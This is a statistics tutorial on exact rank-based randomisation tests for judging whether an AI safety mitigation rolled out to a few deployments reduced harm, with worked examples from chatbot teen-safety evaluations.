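# Rank-based randomisation tests for whether a safety intervention worked when only a few deployments received it

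## The problem of judging a safeguard from a few deployments

A randomisation test is a way to judge whether an intervention had any effect when chance decided who received it. The analyst measures the gap in outcomes between recipients and non-recipients, recalculates it for every other set of recipients that chance could have picked, and checks how extreme the real value is compared with the rest. A rank-based test uses only the order of the outcomes, not their sizes. Ronald Fisher published the idea of randomisation tests in 1935, and economists have recently returned to it for policies that reach very few places, such as a law that only one American state passes. Companies that build AI systems face the same problem when they add a safeguard to a few products and want to know whether it reduced harm.

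Suppose a company runs twelve products on its language models, including a general chatbot, a homework helper and a coding assistant, and turns on a new filter in three of them. Each product is a *deployment*, which is a product, model service or lab that either receives a safeguard as a whole or doesn't receive it. The safeguard, such as a filter, a teen mode or an alert system, is the *mitigation*. The three products with the filter are the treated deployments and the other nine are the controls, so N = 12, N1 = 3 and N0 = 9. Suppose also that the company has settled what counts as harm, as evaluators of real chatbots must do first. For each product, it counts harmful responses per 10,000 conversations in the month before the rollout date and in the month after, then subtracts the first figure from the second to get the product's *change score*. The treated deployments score −8, −6 and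 −4, and the controls score −5, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5.

Harm changed by an average of −6 in the three products with the filter and 0 in those without it. This suggests that the filter helped, but harm also fell by 5 in one product without it, more than in one of the three with it. Economists call the gap of −6 a difference-in-differences estimate. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023) explain in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that such an estimate recovers the average effect on the treated group only if average harm would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the treatment, and if the treatment had no effect before it began. Even then, chance can make the estimate wrong, and the company has to know by how much.

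### What the test is about

Whether the filter caused the fall depends on what would have happened without it. Statisticians express this with *potential outcomes*. Deployment i has one change score if it gets the mitigation, Yᵢ(1), and another if it does not, Yᵢ(0), and the effect on that deployment is the difference between them. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists these pairs in a two-column table, which Donald Rubin named the Science Table. Researchers can observe only one entry in each row.

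A product's outcome before it got the filter cannot fill in the missing entry, because the outcome might have changed anyway. In the textbook's example, a headache goes away after an aspirin but might have gone away without it, and the person before the pill is a different experimental unit from the person after it. The nine controls are there to show how much products change without the filter. The table also assumes that the filter is the same wherever the company installs it, and that one product's outcome does not depend on whether another has the filter. The second assumption would fail if frustrated users took their requests to an unfiltered product.

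We test the *sharp null hypothesis* that the mitigation changed no deployment's outcome, so Yᵢ(1) = Yᵢ(0) for every i. Rubin called it "sharp" because, as *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) explains, every missing entry in the table is known under this hypothesis, since it equals the observed one. This is a stronger claim than "no effect on average". A filter that cut harm by 5 in one product and raised it by 5 in another would leave the average unchanged but still violate the sharp null.

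A test of the null hypothesis produces a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the actual one if the hypothesis is true. The analyst chooses a target false-rejection rate beforehand, called the *nominal level* α and usually set at 5%, and rejects the hypothesis when the p-value is no larger than α. The test's *size* is the rate at which it actually rejects a true null hypothesis. A test is *conservative* if its size is below α. If its size is above α, the company will credit useless safeguards more often than it believes. *Power* is the probability that the test rejects when the mitigation has some given effect. It matters as much as size, because a test that never rejected anything would have a size of zero but could not detect a safeguard that worked.

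### Why the usual t-test goes wrong

The standard tool divides the estimate by its standard error, a measure of how far the estimate would wander by chance, and rejects when the ratio lies beyond about 1.96 in either direction. In the version most economists use, the squared standard error is

σ̂₁²/N1 + σ̂₀²/N0,

where σ̂₁² is the average squared distance of the treated change scores from their own mean, and σ̂₀² is the same quantity for the controls. The attraction is that the two groups may differ in how much they vary.

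Now suppose that only the product with −8 had received the filter, and that the other two treated products are left out. The treated mean is then −8, so the only treated score has a residual (its distance from the fitted value) of zero, and σ̂₁² is zero too. The standard error therefore reflects only the noise in the controls. Their average squared residual is 78/9, or 8.67, and dividing by nine gives 0.96, so the standard error is 0.98 and the t-statistic is −8.2. This large t-statistic is misleading, because the same formula would count a change of 2 as significant, and six of the nine controls moved by 2 or more with no filter. The formula fails here because a single score carries no information about its own spread. Lau and Li (2025) describe this problem of having only one estimate from the treated side in *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test*.

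Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) show how bad this gets with a simulation in *Inference with few treated units*. They drew all treated and control outcomes from the same normal distribution, so the treatment had no effect, and ran the t-test at a nominal 5% level with 100 controls.

| Treated units | Share of true null hypotheses rejected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 16% |
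| 5 | 15% |

The first figure can be checked by hand. With one treated unit and 100 controls, the formula gives a standard error of about a tenth of the outcome's standard deviation, while the real error of the estimate is about one whole standard deviation. The test therefore rejects whenever a standard normal draw is more than about 0.2 from zero, which happens 84% of the time. With two or more treated units, the formula can estimate the variation among them, but the estimate tends to be too low. It uses squared distances from the mean of the same few scores, which are too small on average, by half with two scores and by a fifth with five, and are sometimes close to zero by chance. The company with three treated products should expect a false positive rate of about 22%, even under favourable conditions. Alvarez and colleagues warn that the rate with five treated units could be higher than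 15% in other settings.

Adding more controls does not help. It shrinks the second term of the formula, so the reported standard error falls while the real one hardly changes. A calculation on the same assumptions gives a false-rejection rate of about 57% for one treated deployment and nine controls, and 84% with 100 controls. The share of treated units does not determine whether the ordinary test is reliable. It will usually be reliable with 200 treated deployments among 100,000, which is only 0.2% of the total, but not with three among twelve, which is a quarter.

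A company may have millions of conversations rather than twelve numbers. The usual way to analyse them is a regression with *cluster-robust* standard errors, which allow observations within a group, or cluster, to be correlated in any pattern. Here each product would be a cluster. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) shows that when only one cluster is treated, these standard errors can easily be too small by a factor of five or more, however many conversations the cluster contains. This happens because least squares makes the residuals of the treated observations sum to zero, and the variance formula uses that sum. In *From Coverage to Consequences* (2025), a study of health after a cut in Medicaid coverage with one treated cluster, the cluster-robust test rejected a true null hypothesis more than 59% of the time at a nominal 5% level. Alvarez and colleagues advise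 researchers not to report cluster-robust standard errors in this situation.

*Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) found that the standard tests for a popular modern difference-in-differences method also over-reject, often very severely, when few clusters receive the treatment. A jackknife, which re-estimates the effect with each cluster left out in turn, did much better but could still over-reject substantially. The jackknife fails when only one deployment is treated, because leaving that deployment out leaves no effect to estimate.

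One t-test remains usable if the analyst assumes that treated and control deployments vary equally, because a single pooled variance can then serve for both. In the example with one treated product, pooling raises the standard error from 0.98 to 3.3 and brings the t-statistic down to a far more believable −2.4. In the setting that Alvarez and colleagues simulated, the pooled test has roughly the right size even with one treated unit. However, it uses the controls' spread in place of the treated product's, and the data from one treated product can't confirm that the two are equal. The test also needs normally distributed errors. If the treated product is small and its harm rate varies more from month to month than the controls' rates do, the pooled variance is too low for it and the test again rejects too often. Any method for a single treated deployment has to judge its variability using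 the controls, the deployment's own past or knowledge of how the company chose it.

### Two sources of chance

The twelve products are all the company has, rather than a sample from a larger group, so a reader may reasonably ask what a standard error or a p-value could refer to. This question has two answers, which justify the same arithmetic in different ways.

On the *design-based* view, the randomness comes from which products got the mitigation. The potential outcomes are fixed, and the estimate is uncertain because the lottery could have picked a different three products. This uncertainty remains even when the whole population is observed. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) gives the example of an analyst who observes every purchase by every shopper in a grocery store and is still unsure of an effect, because the assignment could have been different. The analyst sees only one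 of the two columns of the Science Table for each unit. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (2017) remarks that researchers rarely acknowledge this source of uncertainty explicitly outside randomised experiments.

The *model-based* view treats the choice of products as fixed and the outcomes as random. Even with the filter in the same three products, harm could have been different if another jailbreak had circulated that month or a school holiday had fallen at another time. The economist Trygve Haavelmo defended this view in 1944, arguing that a whole population can be regarded as a sample from an infinity of possible decisions. The view also suits events that no lottery could have assigned. Alvarez and colleagues give the example of German reunification, where it is hard to imagine other countries reunifying instead. Analysts usually estimate different quantities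 under the two views. The design-based analyst typically wants the average effect across these twelve products as they were, while the model-based analyst wants the average effect on the treated products over all the ways the month might have gone.

Fisher's idea belongs to the design-based view, in which the test relies entirely on random assignment. In *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, a reprint of the original argument, Fisher (1956) imagines a lady who says she can taste whether milk or tea went into the cup first. She receives eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and has to sort them. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so without this ability she would get them all right once in 70 trials on average. Fisher argues that it is impossible to make the cups exactly alike in temperature, strength or thickness, and also unnecessary. Even if those differences made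 her certain to pick one particular set of four, a fair lottery would assign milk first to that set only once in 70 draws on average. Similarly, the twelve products may differ greatly, but under the sharp null their change scores would have been the same whatever the lottery did, and only the labels "treated" and "control" are random. If the three treated labels fall on extreme scores, either a rare draw has occurred or the hypothesis is false. Rubin called this a "stochastic proof by contradiction".

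Without a lottery, the analyst can do the same calculation, then called a *permutation test*, but has to justify it by assuming *exchangeability*, which means that without the mitigation, every relabelling of the deployments would have been equally probable. This assumption can easily fail when people choose which deployments get the mitigation. *A First Course in Causal Inference* simulates a doctor who knows each patient's response and treats only those who will benefit. The treatment changes the outcome by about −0.5 on average, yet this doctor's treated patients come out 2.17 ahead of the untreated. When a doctor assigns treatment by coin toss instead, the difference is −0.55. A company that installs its filter first where it expects the most benefit is selecting deployments in much the same way as the first doctor selects patients.

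Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, use real data to show how much results can differ between the two justifications. A Melbourne hospital withdrew weekend allied health services from six wards, one ward a month, in an order the investigators had randomised. When Zhang and Zhao shuffled only that order, the simple difference in patients' length of stay gave a p-value of 0.083. When they instead shuffled the patients' wards or months of admission, the p-value was zero to four decimal places. With a better statistic, which adjusted for differences between wards, the true randomisation test gave a p-value of 0.004, so there probably was an effect. But the near-zero p-values depended on patients being interchangeable across wards with different specialties. A company that shuffled individual conversations between its homework helper and its coding assistant would be making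 a similar assumption.

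## Choosing the unit and the measure of harm

The unit of analysis is whatever receives the mitigation as a whole. If a company chose whole products for its filter, shuffling the treatment labels among individual conversations is a mistake. A product with the filter switched on is one treated deployment, whether testers send it ten prompts or ten thousand. Treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from separate units is called *pseudo-replication*, and it's easy to do with chatbots because sending more prompts takes so little effort.

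Extra prompts do help, but only with part of the uncertainty. Suppose that testers send m prompts to each deployment before and after the rollout date. Among deployments without the mitigation, the variance of the measured change scores is roughly

τ² + v/m,

where τ² is the variance of the deployments' real changes and v/m is the measurement error that comes from sampling only m prompts. Sending more prompts shrinks v/m towards zero and leaves τ² where it was. An analyst can only learn how large τ² is by measuring several deployments that did not get the mitigation.

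### One product and 4,000 prompts

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) carefully tests a mitigation in a single product. The Institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media and technology for families. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a teen mode for ChatGPT, a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that it turns on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The Institute had already been testing ChatGPT on teen accounts, so it ran its prompts again after the launch. It sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September.

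Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. On accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent, ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in 33% of its answers to those prompts before the launch and 23% after it. If the 201 answers in each period were independent, the standard error of that ten-point drop would be about 4.5 points, and the drop would be significant in an ordinary test.

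That standard error covers only the choice of prompts. Suppose chatbots' hotline rates also drift between two such windows, for reasons unrelated to any teen mode, with a standard deviation of 8 points. A measured change then has a standard deviation of √(8² + 4.5²), or 9.2 points, so a drop of ten would not be unusual. Ten times as many prompts would reduce the measurement error to 1.4 points but the total only to 8.1. The figure of 8 is invented, and we can't estimate the real one from the Institute's data because the Institute reports no comparison product in either window. With one treated deployment and no controls, we also can't rank the change against any others.

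Claude, Gemini and Meta AI could have served as controls, since Common Sense Media (2025) had assessed them alongside ChatGPT the previous November. Adult ChatGPT accounts might have served too, since they run in the same product without the teen settings. The Youth AI Safety Institute did open accounts registered to 19-year-olds, but used them only to test whether ChatGPT would detect a teenager and switch modes, which it never did. The Institute acknowledges that, without controls, it can't separate the effect of teen mode from that of any change in the underlying model between July and late September.

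It was also unclear when the treatment began. OpenAI's new alerts to parents about eating disorders went live on 10 September, more than two weeks into the "after" window. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that much of the testing might have taken place before parental controls were fully active. OpenAI told the Institute that parent and teen accounts had to be linked for about three hours before alerts could arrive. In a dedicated alert test, some of the new accounts had been linked for less than that and others for longer, and none produced an alert. An "after" window that starts before the mitigation is working will usually understate its effect, so the analyst should start the window once checks confirm that the feature is on, rather than on the announcement date.

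OpenAI rolled the features out to teen accounts gradually. If it had randomised the order, each account would have been a unit, giving a great many units. A company that can assign a mitigation account by account should usually do so. The methods for a handful of deployments are for mitigations that reach a whole product at once, or for outside evaluators who have no say in the rollout.

### Many trials on few platforms

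A study that adds more products still has pseudo-replication if the analyst counts conversations as the units. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, a study led by Singapore's media regulator, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 trials, each a 20-turn conversation between a chatbot and a simulated user in a suicidal crisis. On each of eight platform configurations, they ran ten trials for every combination of six personas and two stages of crisis. Four configurations were companion apps (Replika and three characters on Character.AI), and four were general models (Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5). A language model flagged harmful behaviour in the transcripts.

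At least five harmful behaviours occurred in 92.5%, 86.7% and 85.0% of trials with the three Character.AI characters and in 76.7% of trials with Replika. The share was 82.5% for Grok, 35.8% for Gemini, 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10.0% for Claude. Liao and colleagues compared the two groups with chi-square tests, which treat every trial as independent, and every comparison gave p < 0.001.

The companion apps' average rate is 49 points higher than the general models'. Treating the 480 trials on each side as independent gives that gap a standard error of 2.7 points. Treating the eight platforms as the units, and calculating the standard error from the spread among them, gives 16.7 points, six times as large. Most of the increase comes from the general models, whose rates range from 10% to 82.5% although the sampling error in each is under 5 points. Another thousand trials per model would make each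 of those four rates more precise but would not narrow the spread among them.

A permutation test over platforms compares the real grouping with all 70 ways to choose four platforms from eight, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70 (0.014) for a one-sided test and 2/70 for a two-sided test. Because Grok, a general product, did worse than Replika, a companion app, two of the 70 choices are at least as extreme as the real one, and the one-sided p-value is 0.029. This overstates the evidence, because the three characters all ran on one Character.AI model, which leaves two companion products to compare with four general ones. There are only 15 ways to choose two products from six, so no p-value can fall below 0.067.

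The chi-square tests address whether these particular products behaved differently with these personas in mid-2026, and the gaps are so large that they almost certainly did. The tests cannot show that companion apps as a category are more dangerous than general models. Liao and colleagues place Grok in the high-harm tier, which suggests that the type of product isn't the whole explanation.

An analyst can also correct for pseudo-replication at one level and leave it at another. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, scored 2,100 responses from three OpenAI models. To avoid pseudo-replication, they averaged the ten responses in each conversation, which left 70 numbers per model instead of 700. This accounts for the similarity of turns within a conversation, but each model's 70 conversations are still five runs each of 14 scenarios with that same model. Their finding that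 crisis detection rose from 8.41 out of 10 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini is good evidence about those two models, but a claim about newer generations of models would rest on only one model from each generation.

### From conversations to change scores

The remedy is to reduce each deployment to its change score before testing, using the same prompts or the same definition of an incident in both windows. The test then uses N scores, however many conversations there were. Each deployment counts once, although those with fewer prompts will have noisier scores.

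*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes enough detail to show this with real data. The researchers simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbot configurations, accessed through the developers' programming interfaces. They ran each configuration through the scenarios twice, once with no added prompt and once with a system prompt (a standing instruction that the user doesn't see). The prompt gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and instructed the chatbot to put safety first, discourage emotional dependence and direct teenagers in danger to emergency help. A language model then rated the conversations on 22 safety criteria written with clinicians.

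Each chatbot is its own control here, so the score is the failure rate with the prompt minus the rate without it, rather than the rate after minus the rate before. GPT-6.1 Sol failed 59 of 421 applicable ratings without the prompt (14.0%) and 42 of 426 with it (9.9%), so its score is −4.2 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for the five model families that Mock and colleagues entered more than once, with changes calculated from the unrounded rates.

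| Configuration | Failed without prompt | Failed with prompt | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.1% | 43.6% | −17.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.4% | 35.5% | −26.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 61.4% | 31.4% | −30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.4% | 17.0% | −7.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14.0% | 9.9% | −4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.5% | 13.9% | −17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31.3% | 16.1% | −15.2 |
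| Grok 4.5 | 52.2% | 21.8% | −30.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43.4% | 20.0% | −23.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, minimal reasoning | 40.1% | 14.5% | −25.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, extra-high reasoning | 28.9% | 7.5% | −21.3 |

The other seven configurations improved by 9 to 23 points, so the evaluation yields 18 scores, all negative. If the prompt did nothing, each score would be as likely to be positive as negative, and all 18 would be negative about once in 262,000 tries. The prompt clearly reduced failures on this test. The test can't establish whether it would reduce harm to real teenagers, because the conversations were simulated and the chatbots lacked the filters and settings of the finished products.

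The table also shows why a change score is better than comparing products only after the rollout. Suppose a company had given the prompt to Gemini 3.6 Flash but not to GPT-6.1 Sol. The treated model would then fail 43.6% of ratings and the untreated one 14.0%, so the prompt would look harmful even though it had cut the treated model's failure rate by 17.5 percentage points. Subtracting each model's earlier failure rate removes lasting differences between models. Across all 18 configurations, the standard deviation is 14 points for failure rates without the prompt and 8 points for change scores.

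Subtracting the earlier rate adds its measurement error to the result. If the before and after rates have equal variance σ² and correlation r, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − r), which is smaller than σ² only when r is above one half. In the data of Mock and colleagues the correlation is about 0.85, so subtraction reduces the variance. It may not do so for rare incidents, because a product's count in one month can be a poor predictor of its count in the next.

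The analyst also has to choose whether to measure improvement as a difference or a ratio. Grok 4.5 improved the most in percentage points, by 30.4, but the Muse Spark configuration with extra-high reasoning improved the most in proportion. Its failures fell by 74%, compared with 58% for Grok. A model that starts with a 14% failure rate can't improve by 30 points. Using ranks doesn't avoid this choice, because the two scales put the deployments in different orders. The company should choose the scale before seeing any results.

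### Products that share a base model

The 18 configurations in *SAFE-Teen* come from 12 model families, and one model, Muse Spark 1.3, appears twice with different reasoning settings. Relatives tend to respond alike. The two GPT models improved by 4 and 7 points and the two Grok models by 23 and 30, although the three Gemini models were more spread out. A rough calculation from the eleven configurations in the table puts their *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation that lies between families and not within them, at about 0.7. With families of average size m and an intraclass correlation of ρ, n configurations carry about as much information as

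n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

unrelated ones. Here that turns eleven into about six. Five families are too few for a precise estimate, but the correlation is plainly not zero. Fortunately the conclusion about the prompt survives a stricter count. If each family is one unit, there are 12 average scores, all negative, which would happen by luck once in 4,096 tries.

With only three or four treated deployments, a mistake in choosing the unit matters more, and the right unit depends on how the company assigned the mitigation. Suppose twelve products run on four base models, three products to each, and the company picks three products at random and puts a filter in front of them. There are twelve units, even though some products share a base model, because similarity among their change scores doesn't make the draw less fair.

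Now suppose the company trains the safeguard into one of the base models. The three products on that model all receive it together, so the unit is the base model, N is 4 and N1 is 1. There are 220 ways to choose three products from twelve, but most of them mix products from different base models, which the company could not have done by retraining one model. A test that used all 220 could give a p-value as low as 0.005, but the smallest p-value possible with four base models is 0.25.

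If the mitigation wasn't assigned at random, a shared base model is a problem even when the mitigation is applied to individual products, because a new version of the model changes all of them at once. Keeman and Keeman gave GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini identical user messages and system prompts, and GPT-5-mini scored higher on crisis detection but lower on advice safety (9.28, compared with 9.70 for GPT-4o). Such model changes are frequent. According to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026), GPT-6 began replacing GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT's main Chat tab on 7 October, nine days after the Institute's second test window closed, and did worse on some teen safety tests in OpenAI's own safety report. An update that changes every product's score by the same amount cancels out when the analyst compares treated and control deployments, but an update that reaches only the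 treated products can't be distinguished from an effect of the mitigation. A company should therefore record which model version each product ran on in both windows, and freeze the versions if it can.

### When the mitigation changes the measurement

Many mitigations change how much harm is recorded as well as how much occurs. Suppose a product has 100 harmful conversations a month and its monitoring catches 20. A new alert system reduces the number to 60 but catches half of them, so the company records 30 incidents. Recorded harm has risen by 50% even though actual harm has fallen by 40%. A randomisation test on the recorded counts would be valid and could well reject the sharp null hypothesis, since the mitigation did change the number of recorded incidents. It would be a mistake, however, to interpret that result as the mitigation's effect on harm.

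The alerts in ChatGPT's teen mode show how counting alerts as incidents can mislead. Before the launch, the Youth AI Safety Institute sent 541 prompts that warranted a crisis resource on a parent-linked account and received two alerts. After the launch, it sent 251 such prompts on another account and again received two alerts. Someone who counted alerts as incidents would conclude that the rate of crises had more than doubled, from 3.7 to 8.0 per 1,000 prompts, even though the testers had written all the prompts. One of the later alerts concerned disordered eating, a category introduced the day before the test that triggered the alert.

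Counting how often a safeguard acts can make an intervention look successful even when harm has increased. With Study mode off, ChatGPT's new homework reminder appeared in 91% of the Institute's test runs, but ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80 runs, compared with about 80% of runs before the launch.

Independent testing avoids most of this, because testers can send every deployment the same prompts in both windows. But they still have to choose what to score. Suppose harm is the share of the 201 crisis prompts that ChatGPT answered without some form of help, so a positive change score means more harm. The score is +10 if help means a hotline, +3 if it means any crisis resource, including a named professional or general medical service, and −7 if it means a suggestion to talk to a trusted adult. An analyst who chose the definition after seeing the numbers could make the same product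 look worse, barely changed or better. A pass-or-fail threshold is a poor alternative. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets a minimum of 95% for detecting clear crisis disclosures, and ChatGPT's referrals fell short in both windows, so a pass-or-fail measure would show no change.

A scoring guide may also reward what the mitigation tells the chatbot to do. The prompt that Mock and colleagues used told chatbots to avoid emotional dependence, and outright failures on that criterion fell from 54% to 15%, while partly adequate responses rose from 42% to 67%. If only full passes count as safe, the failure rate fell from 96% to 82%, an improvement of 14 points instead of 39. The number of ratings can also change, because a criterion applies only when the conversation reaches its subject, and what the chatbot says affects where the conversation goes. With the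 prompt, Grok 4.5 had 400 applicable ratings instead of 435, and Mistral Large 4 had 546 instead of 511. A mitigation that steered users away from a dangerous subject could remove its easiest cases from the calculation and leave a higher failure rate among the rest. One protection is to divide by the number of scenarios, which is the same in both conditions.

Automated judges add another risk. The judge in *SAFE-Teen* agreed with the majority of clinicians on 91% of the items they checked, but most of those items concerned whether a criterion applied, and agreement on response quality was only moderate. Errors that are equally common before and after the intervention only add noise to the change score. Errors that depend on an answer's style are worse, because mitigations alter style. Keeman and Keeman cite research in which superficial features, especially apologetic language, flipped automated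 judges' safety preferences by up to 98%. A filter that made a chatbot apologise might therefore improve the score without making anyone safer. If clinicians scored a sample of the answers without knowing which window each came from, their scores would expose the problem, unless the new style revealed the window.

Incident counts remain useful because they come from real users, whom no test battery reproduces. A battery can miss behaviour that depends on an account's history. When the Youth AI Safety Institute tested alerts, its testers saw them only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and never on the more than a dozen new accounts they tried. In *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*, the Institute argues that running real test accounts comes closer to a teenager's experience than sending scripted personas through a programming interface, but it concedes that this is slower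 and that a researcher with a test account still isn't a teenager. For a company with twelve products, a fixed battery that outsiders run on all twelve in both windows is the safer choice for the main change score. Incident counts can serve as a second outcome if the company applies the same detection method to every product throughout. For instance, it could run the new alert system on the controls too, recording what the system would have flagged without alerting anyone.

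## Running the test when the deployments were chosen by lot

Suppose a company with twelve products picks three at random and turns on a filter in them. It then calculates a change score for each product, measured in harmful responses per 10,000 conversations. The treated products score −4.1, −3.0 and −1.9, and the controls score −2.2, −1.1, −0.8, −0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 6.0. The randomisation test has four steps.

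1. Before seeing the scores, choose a statistic that should be low if the filter works. One choice is the *rank sum*: number all twelve deployments from the largest fall in harm (1) to the largest rise (12) and add up the treated deployments' numbers. Another is the mean difference, the average treated score minus the average control score.
2. List every assignment the lottery could have produced. There are C(12, 3) = 220 ways to choose three products from twelve, and these form the reference set.
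3. Recalculate the statistic for each assignment, leaving every change score with its product and moving only the labels "treated" and "control".
4. Take the share of the assignments whose statistic is at least as extreme as the actual one, counting the actual assignment itself. That share is the p-value.

The third step relies on the sharp null hypothesis, under which the scores would have been the same whatever the lottery did.

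The treated deployments rank 1, 2 and 4, because a control with −2.2 comes third, and their rank sum is 7. Only the assignment with ranks 1, 2 and 3 has a lower sum. Two of the 220 assignments are therefore at least as extreme as the real one, so p = 2/220, or 0.009. The mean difference is −3.3 and gives the same p-value, since the only way to lower it is to swap the treated product with −1.9 for the control with −2.2. The treated products in the earlier filter example, with scores of −8, −6 and −4, also rank 1, 2 and 4, so p would again be 0.009 if a lottery had chosen them.

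*A First Course in Causal Inference* applies this arithmetic to James Lind's eighteenth-century scurvy trial, treating the allocation as random. Two of the twelve sailors ate oranges and lemons, and they were the only ones to recover. There are 66 ways to choose two sailors from twelve, so p = 1/66, or 0.015.

The list in the second step must contain exactly the assignments that the lottery could have produced. If the company had sorted its products into three groups of four and drawn one from each, only 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 assignments would have been possible, and the other 156 would not belong in the reference set. Heß (2017), in *Randomization inference with Stata*, warns that a test that ignores how the assignment was made gives inappropriate results.

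With many deployments the list becomes too long to go through. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 from 100. The analyst can then draw R assignments at random, count the number k that are at least as extreme as the real one, and use

p = (1 + k) / (1 + R).

The added ones stand for the actual assignment. Without them p could be zero, which is impossible for a valid p-value when the number of assignments is finite. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) notes that naive use of random permutations can make a test reject far too often, especially when an analyst runs many tests at once. With 12 or 20 deployments, a computer can avoid this problem by listing every assignment, which takes only moments.

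### Why the test is exact

The proof is by counting. Let M be the number of possible assignments, all equally probable, and let p(a) be the p-value the company would report if the lottery produced assignment a. Under the sharp null, the change scores do not depend on the draw, so every assignment is compared with the same list of M statistics, and all M values of p(a) are fixed before the draw.

Let a* be the least extreme assignment with p(a) ≤ α. Every assignment with p(a) ≤ α is then at least as extreme as a*. By the definition of the p-value, exactly M × p(a*) assignments are at least as extreme as a*, and this is at most αM because p(a*) ≤ α. So at most αM assignments have p(a) ≤ α. The lottery picks each assignment with probability 1/M, so the p-value is α or less with probability at most α.

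This argument requires a fair lottery and the sharp null, but not normal distributions, equal variances or a large N. A small p-value is therefore evidence against the claim that the filter changed no product at all, and not directly against the claim that its average effect was zero.

In the example, rejecting at a rank sum of 10 or less gives a size of exactly 5%, because rank sums of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 come from 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 assignments, or 11 of the 220. No cutoff gives exactly 1%. Rejecting at 7 or less gives a size of 0.9%, and including 8 raises it to 1.8%. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) presents a theorem by Wassily Hoeffding that makes the size exact by adding a second lottery. Here, the test would also reject with probability 0.1 when the rank sum is 8, giving a size of (2 + 0.1 × 2)/220, or exactly 1%. Analysts usually skip the second lottery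 and accept a slightly conservative test. The gaps between attainable p-values grow as the number of assignments shrinks, and with very few deployments even the smallest p-value can be too large to reject.

When only one deployment is treated, there are N possible assignments, and the rank sum and the mean difference put them in the same order. The p-value is the treated deployment's rank divided by N. The treated product with a score of −8 ranks first of ten, so its p-value is 0.1, despite its misleading t-statistic of −8.2.

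The choice of test also affects whether published results are significant. Heß cites the economist Alwyn Young, who used randomisation inference to reanalyse almost 2,000 regressions from more than 50 articles. More than 10% of the originally significant results were no longer significant at the same level.

### One side or two, and what to do with ties

The tests above are one-sided, because they count only low values of the statistic as evidence. A company that also wants to know whether its filter backfired needs a two-sided test. *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* (Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) defines the two-sided p-value as the share of assignments whose statistic is at least as large in absolute value as the actual one. For a rank sum, we must first subtract its average over all assignments, N1(N + 1)/2, which is 19.5 here. Four assignments,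 two at each end, have rank sums at least as far from 19.5 as the actual one, so p = 4/220, or 0.018.

With the mean difference as the statistic, twelve assignments have a difference of at least 3.3 in one direction or the other, so p = 12/220, or 0.055, and the test no longer rejects at the 5% level. In ten of the twelve, harm rose more in the treated group, and all ten put the control that rose by 6.0 in that group, so one bad month in a product without the filter has changed the test's result. Doubling the smaller one-sided p-value is another valid way to make a test two-sided, and it gives 0.018 for both statistics. The company should choose one version before it sees the data. If the test is one-sided, it should also choose the direction in advance, because an analyst who picks the direction afterwards can double the false-rejection rate.

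One of those ten assignments is an exact tie. If the products scoring 6.0, 0.9 and −1.1 had been the treated ones, the mean difference would have been +3.289, the same size as the real −3.289. Computers store most decimals with a small rounding error, so a program can miss a tie like this. The p-value would then be 11/220, exactly 0.05, and the company would reject the null because of a rounding error. Comparing the statistics with a small tolerance prevents this. Ties count as "at least as extreme" in both the validity proof and Heß's software, which makes the p-value slightly larger and never too small.

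Two deployments can also have the same change score, especially when incidents are rare. The usual remedy is to give each the average of the ranks they would have occupied. If the company had rounded its scores to whole numbers, the treated product with −1.9 and the control with −2.2 would both have scored −2 and shared the rank 3.5. The treated rank sum would be 6.5, one other assignment would match it, and p would still be 2/220. Printed tables of the rank sum are calculated for data without ties, but the recalculated list needs no change. Adding a little random noise to separate tied scores is also valid, but here the p-value would be 1/220 or 2/220 depending on the noise, so two analysts with the same data could report different results.

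### Ranks or averages

The main reason to use ranks is that they limit the influence of extreme scores. The control that rose by 6.0 ranks twelfth, and would still do so if it had risen by 60. The drawback is that ranks also limit the influence of extreme improvements. Suppose the controls are as before but the treated deployments score −12.0, −0.3 and 0.2. One product improved enormously and the other two hardly changed.

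| Treated scores | Mean difference | p, mean difference | Rank sum | p, rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.1, −3.0, −1.9 | −3.3 | 2/220 = 0.009 | 7 | 2/220 = 0.009 |
| −12.0, −0.3, 0.2 | −4.3 | 32/220 = 0.145 | 16 | 66/220 = 0.30 |

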